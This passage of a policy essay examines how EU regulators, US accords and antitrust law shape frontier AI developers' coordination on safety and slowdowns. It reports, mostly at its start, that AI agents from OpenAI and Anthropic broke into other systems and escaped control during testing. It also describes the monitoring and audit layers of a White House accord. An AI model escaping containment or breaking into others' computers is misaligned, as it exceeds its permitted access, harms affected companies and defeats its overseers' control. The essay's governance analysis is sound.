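After the summer's break-ins, the office sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, as ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*.

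The break-ins happened during testing, and lawyers disputed whether the Act covered them, as Constantin reported in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). The Act excludes research and testing, but it also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that come from developing them, which is hard to do if everything before release is exempt.

A Commission official took a middle position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading would let the EU act on a test in California once its effects reached Europe, but not stop a risky test in advance, when intervention would be most useful.

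Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that by early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information. The sources suggested that it might treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which is a broader argument than the one about effects in Europe. If EU courts accepted the broader argument, a developer that sells in Europe would have to take European law into account when running its American laboratory.

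Both companies had signed the whole code, so signing did not protect them. Their openness about the break-ins may have made them easier to investigate, and other developers could conclude that saying less is safer. The Commission can reduce that risk by punishing concealment more heavily than promptly reported incidents.

The usual maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales. For a developer that earns 15% of its revenue in Europe, that is a fifth of its annual European sales, which would hurt but probably wouldn't make it leave the European market. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing, but such an order covers only the European market, so the developer could keep training and selling the model elsewhere.

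President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a formal case could bring retaliation. In Bradford's theory, rules can spread without an agreement between governments because companies comply for commercial reasons. But if Washington threatened tariffs over a fine, the Commission would have to weigh enforcing the AI Act against protecting European exports, and the rule's spread would no longer depend only on developers' own costs.

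## How the small number of AI developers changes the spread of rules

Only a few companies develop frontier AI. When the European Commission wanted details of the summer's break-ins, it had to write to only two of them. But these companies are close rivals, and a refusal by one important member can keep even a small group from acting, so a limit on AI developers may not be easier to agree on than a limit on fishing.

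### Hundreds of boats, three governments

At the end of 1991, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea had about 750 driftnet vessels between them. The owners answered mainly to these three administrations, so a few government decisions could restrict hundreds of boats without anyone having to persuade each owner.

Frontier AI has far fewer units to restrict. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Adding the leading Chinese developers might double the number. Nearly all of them are subject to the US or Chinese government, so about as few governments matter as in the driftnet case.

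The main difference from driftnet fishing is that each frontier AI developer accounts for a much larger share of the activity. A single Taiwanese captain who gave up driftnets would have changed almost nothing, while OpenAI or Anthropic could stop a large share of frontier development by itself. Companies can therefore start a limit without waiting for a government. They can also block one that depends on their consent, so an agreement that needs two governments and six companies requires all eight to agree.

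### The chance that everyone joins

In a simple model where each of *n* actors joins independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them join is *pⁿ*, which is higher when there are fewer actors.

| Actors who must all join | Chance if each is 90% likely to join | Chance if each is 50% likely to join |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 25% |
| 3 | 73% | 13% |
| 6 | 53% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 4% | About one in a billion |

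Six actors that are each 90% likely to join have about the same chance of all joining as thirty actors that are each about 98% likely. But having few actors helps little when each one's decision is uncertain, because six companies that are each as likely to refuse as to join will almost never all join.

The model also treats the companies' decisions as independent, which is wrong for rivals. At the opposite extreme, all six make the same decision. This raises the chance that everyone joins from 53% to 90%, but it also raises the chance that nobody joins from one in a million to 10%.

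An AI developer that slows down alone can lose customers, staff and investors to the others, so each developer's choices depend on what the others do. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) gives the example of a 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused because none could be confident that the others would.

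### When one refusal stops the rest

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a model for decisions of this kind. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts a riot alone, the second joins because one person is already rioting, and eventually all 100 riot. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the riot would stop at one person, although the two crowds are almost identical.

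Companies care more about large rivals than small ones, so a version for AI developers should count market share. The figures below are invented.

| Company | Market share | Share that must already have joined before this company will |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 40% |
| C | 15% | 60% |
| D | 10% | 75% |
| E | 5% | 85% |
| F | 5% | 90% |

Company A joins first, which is enough for B to join. Together they have the 65% that C requires, and eventually all six companies join. If A refuses, none of the others joins, even though they are no less willing. If B refuses, only A joins, whereas a refusal by F doesn't affect the others.

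A cascade can stop in a large group too, as Granovetter's crowd shows. But a large group usually has several members with similar thresholds, so if one refuses, another can keep the cascade going. Among six companies of very different sizes, there may be no such substitute.

### DuPont changes its mind

The makers of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, were also a small group. The dominant one, the American chemical company DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and about half of America's.

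In the mid-1970s DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reliable evidence showed that they endangered health. It then spent years opposing regulation and cut back its search for substitutes around 1980. In 1986 it endorsed international limits on CFCs. In early March 1988 three senators asked it to keep its promise, and DuPont replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later it announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

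A scientific panel had meanwhile reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, so the evidence had changed. DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its position. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and governments had agreed six months earlier to halve CFC use. Few customers would buy DuPont's more expensive substitutes while CFCs were cheap and legal. A ban would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont expected to be a leader in it.

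DuPont's example gives reason not to expect companies to act before governments do. The company took more than a decade to act on its early promise, and did so only after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol. Its phase-out decision then probably made the deeper cuts of 1990 easier, because governments could see that the largest producer considered them feasible.

### Does frontier AI have a profitable substitute?

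A developer could sell a model that is as capable as its rivals' but easier to control. Businesses may well pay more for agents that don't break into other people's computers. Developers that already test their models thoroughly could therefore profit from a rule that made everyone do so, much as DuPont profited from the CFC ban. But while a safer model could replace carelessly developed ones, it would not make up for the sales a company lost under a ceiling on capability.

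A joint slowdown could save the companies money. When a rival releases something better every few months, a company has little time to earn back what it spent on training each model. If all developers slowed down together, each model would sell for longer, and the companies could put off buying some chips. This saving is probably the closest thing frontier AI has to DuPont's substitute. But it would disappear if one important rival carried on, and part of it would come at the expense of customers who had to make do with older models, which is the kind of harm competition law is meant to prevent.

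### Promises made and withdrawn

Fifteen American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, made more extensive commitments. Four more companies joined later.

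The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit and to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. About a dozen of the twenty companies had published a framework by the spring of 2025, and the others faced no penalty.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that pledge in a new version of its policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

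In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic had a threshold of zero in 2023, meaning it would act even if no other company did, and a high threshold by 2026. OpenAI gave itself similar freedom in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Each company can sincerely want AI development to slow down while waiting for the other to act first.

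Many of their employees seem to recognise the problem. In July 2026 more than 1,200 staff at the leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, such as ways to check that it was happening, but they did not ask any company to slow down.

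On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He proposed three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
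- Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same access. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the summer's break-ins.

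### Outsiders with a desk

On 15 October Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the research group that measures task horizons. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's publications but cannot veto its findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions.

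SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also works with and pays the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

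OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a later and weaker promise to the White House. Mowshowitz hoped the company would build on this first phase to fulfil the original pledge.

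Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the OpenAI agreement, warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. METR's access at Anthropic meets much of the first condition. The influence of its findings will become clear only when an evaluator advises against a training run that the company wants to pursue.

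Independent evaluators could also make a later agreement more likely. A company that will slow down only if its rivals do has to know what those rivals are doing in their labs, and an evaluator trusted by every company could provide that information without revealing trade secrets.

### The White House accord

The weaker promise was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed on 29 September 2026. It is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers:

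- The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
- An external auditor or evaluator tests the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement.

The accord covers training as well as release, which matters after the events of the summer, but it names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, so two companies could both pass after very different tests. None of the layers requires a company to slow down or stop.

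The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. Much of this is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense for Anthropic, which already had outside evaluators. It may require more of a company such as Meta, which signed neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor the November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

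All six companies signed seventeen days after Amodei's essay appeared. A small group can evidently move fast when the host government invites it and the promises require little of it, but this is poor evidence that the same six companies would accept a limit on training.

### Which company practices became law

Some voluntary practices have since become legal duties, although company promises were not the only source of the laws.

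| Practice | Early voluntary version | Legal duty by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for severe risks | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2023; Seoul commitments, 2024 | California since January 2026; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028 |
| Protect models from theft | White House commitments, 2023 | EU, for the most powerful models |
| Let outsiders check safety | White House commitments, 2023 | Illinois, through yearly audits from 2028 |
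| Give evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic and OpenAI pledges, 2026 | None |
| Do not develop a model whose risks remain intolerable | Anthropic, 2023; Seoul commitments, 2024 | No general duty |

Lawmakers have mostly copied developers' promises to document, report and check their work, but not the promise to stop when a model is too risky. New York removed its closest equivalent, a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The leading developers already disclosed information routinely, so they had little reason to fight a law that required everyone to do it, whereas a duty to stop would have imposed a new burden on them.

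California's law holds a developer to its own published plan, but lets the developer weaken that plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic removed its pause pledge, and it did nothing to prevent such a change. Making promises enforceable can discourage companies from making strong ones, because they can be fined for breaking them.

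Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, set out principles for legislation and listed the steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei treated his five main elements as a minimum and opposed a broad federal override of state laws. If Congress followed that approach, Anthropic's current practice would again be a model for the law.

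### Who benefits from the rules

Companies that help write a rule may use it to hold back competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of firms that ask for regulation and an exemption from competition law at the same time. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". The Indian Express reported both remarks in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

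David Sacks, then an adviser to Trump, made a similar accusation in 2025 over Anthropic's support for California's SB 53. The law's heaviest duties don't apply to companies below its revenue threshold, so it is poorly suited to hurting start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*, Anthropic was also the only major AI company that openly backed the law, and OpenAI reportedly used legal threats against some of the law's supporters. If the law had been designed to protect the largest developers, more of them would probably have supported it.

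Ferguson's suspicion is still reasonable, since a company's interest in a rule is a good reason to look closely at the details. But that interest doesn't show that the rule is bad. Ending the use of CFCs was right even though DuPont expected to gain from it.

### When rivals may agree to stop

The Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds without considering justifications. Agreements to limit output are the classic example, and a joint pause by AI developers looks very much like one.

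Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares the legal risk of three versions:

| Version | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
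| Each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, who orders the pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies sign a formal agreement to stop | Highest, because a court could condemn it without hearing the safety case |

The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments and checks on whether others keep them, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it weighed the benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

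Several current and former officials say no antitrust exemption is necessary. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, that policy doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. An older law that protects joint research also gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

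OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Amodei wanted a narrow one. They may both be right, because warning a rival about an attack is very different from agreeing to delay a model. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors to debate it.

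A law requiring every developer to stop at a certain threshold would largely remove the legal problem, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. It would also solve Granovetter's problem, because no company would have to stop first. The host governments would then decide whether developers had to stop.

### What the host governments protect

In May 2026 Trump cancelled an event to sign an order on voluntary reviews of new models because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Fortune (2026). He later signed a version without a ceremony. In August Sacks argued that an AI regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval and handicap the country against China, Fortune (2026) reported.

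Trump also rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The criticism had some basis, because although Amodei wanted eventual coordination with authoritarian governments, he also supported tighter restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. China would therefore be joining a slowdown that Amodei had designed to keep it behind.

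Neither government protects its developers unconditionally. The United States restricted Anthropic's models in June when it saw a threat to national security. It seems to be protecting its lead over China more than any company's freedom to release models. A limit that also verifiably bound Chinese developers might therefore meet less resistance than one that bound only American developers.

### New entrants

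Even if every current frontier developer agreed to a limit, others could catch up. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about three months on average. Epoch had earlier estimated a gap closer to a year, and the gap may have changed again since October 2025. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them, and anyone with enough computing power can then modify the model, not only the staff of a few companies.

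New entrants also make unanimity harder. If each company has an independent 90% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join falls from 53% with six companies to 28% with twelve. The ozone treaty dealt with producers outside it by restricting trade with them. AI developers can't do that by themselves, although governments could deny newcomers advanced chips.

Some trailing developers improve their models by training them on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation. A slowdown among the leading developers might therefore slow these developers too, though nobody knows by how much.

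If the followers kept their usual speed, the leaders could delay the frontier only by the length of their lead. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead and halve their speed. After a year they have made six months of progress, and the followers have caught up. The most advanced model is then six months behind where it would otherwise have been. A complete stop would cause the same delay, but the followers would catch up sooner. Amodei hoped that a slowdown would give safety research "an extra year or two", which is longer than the leaders could gain without binding the followers too.
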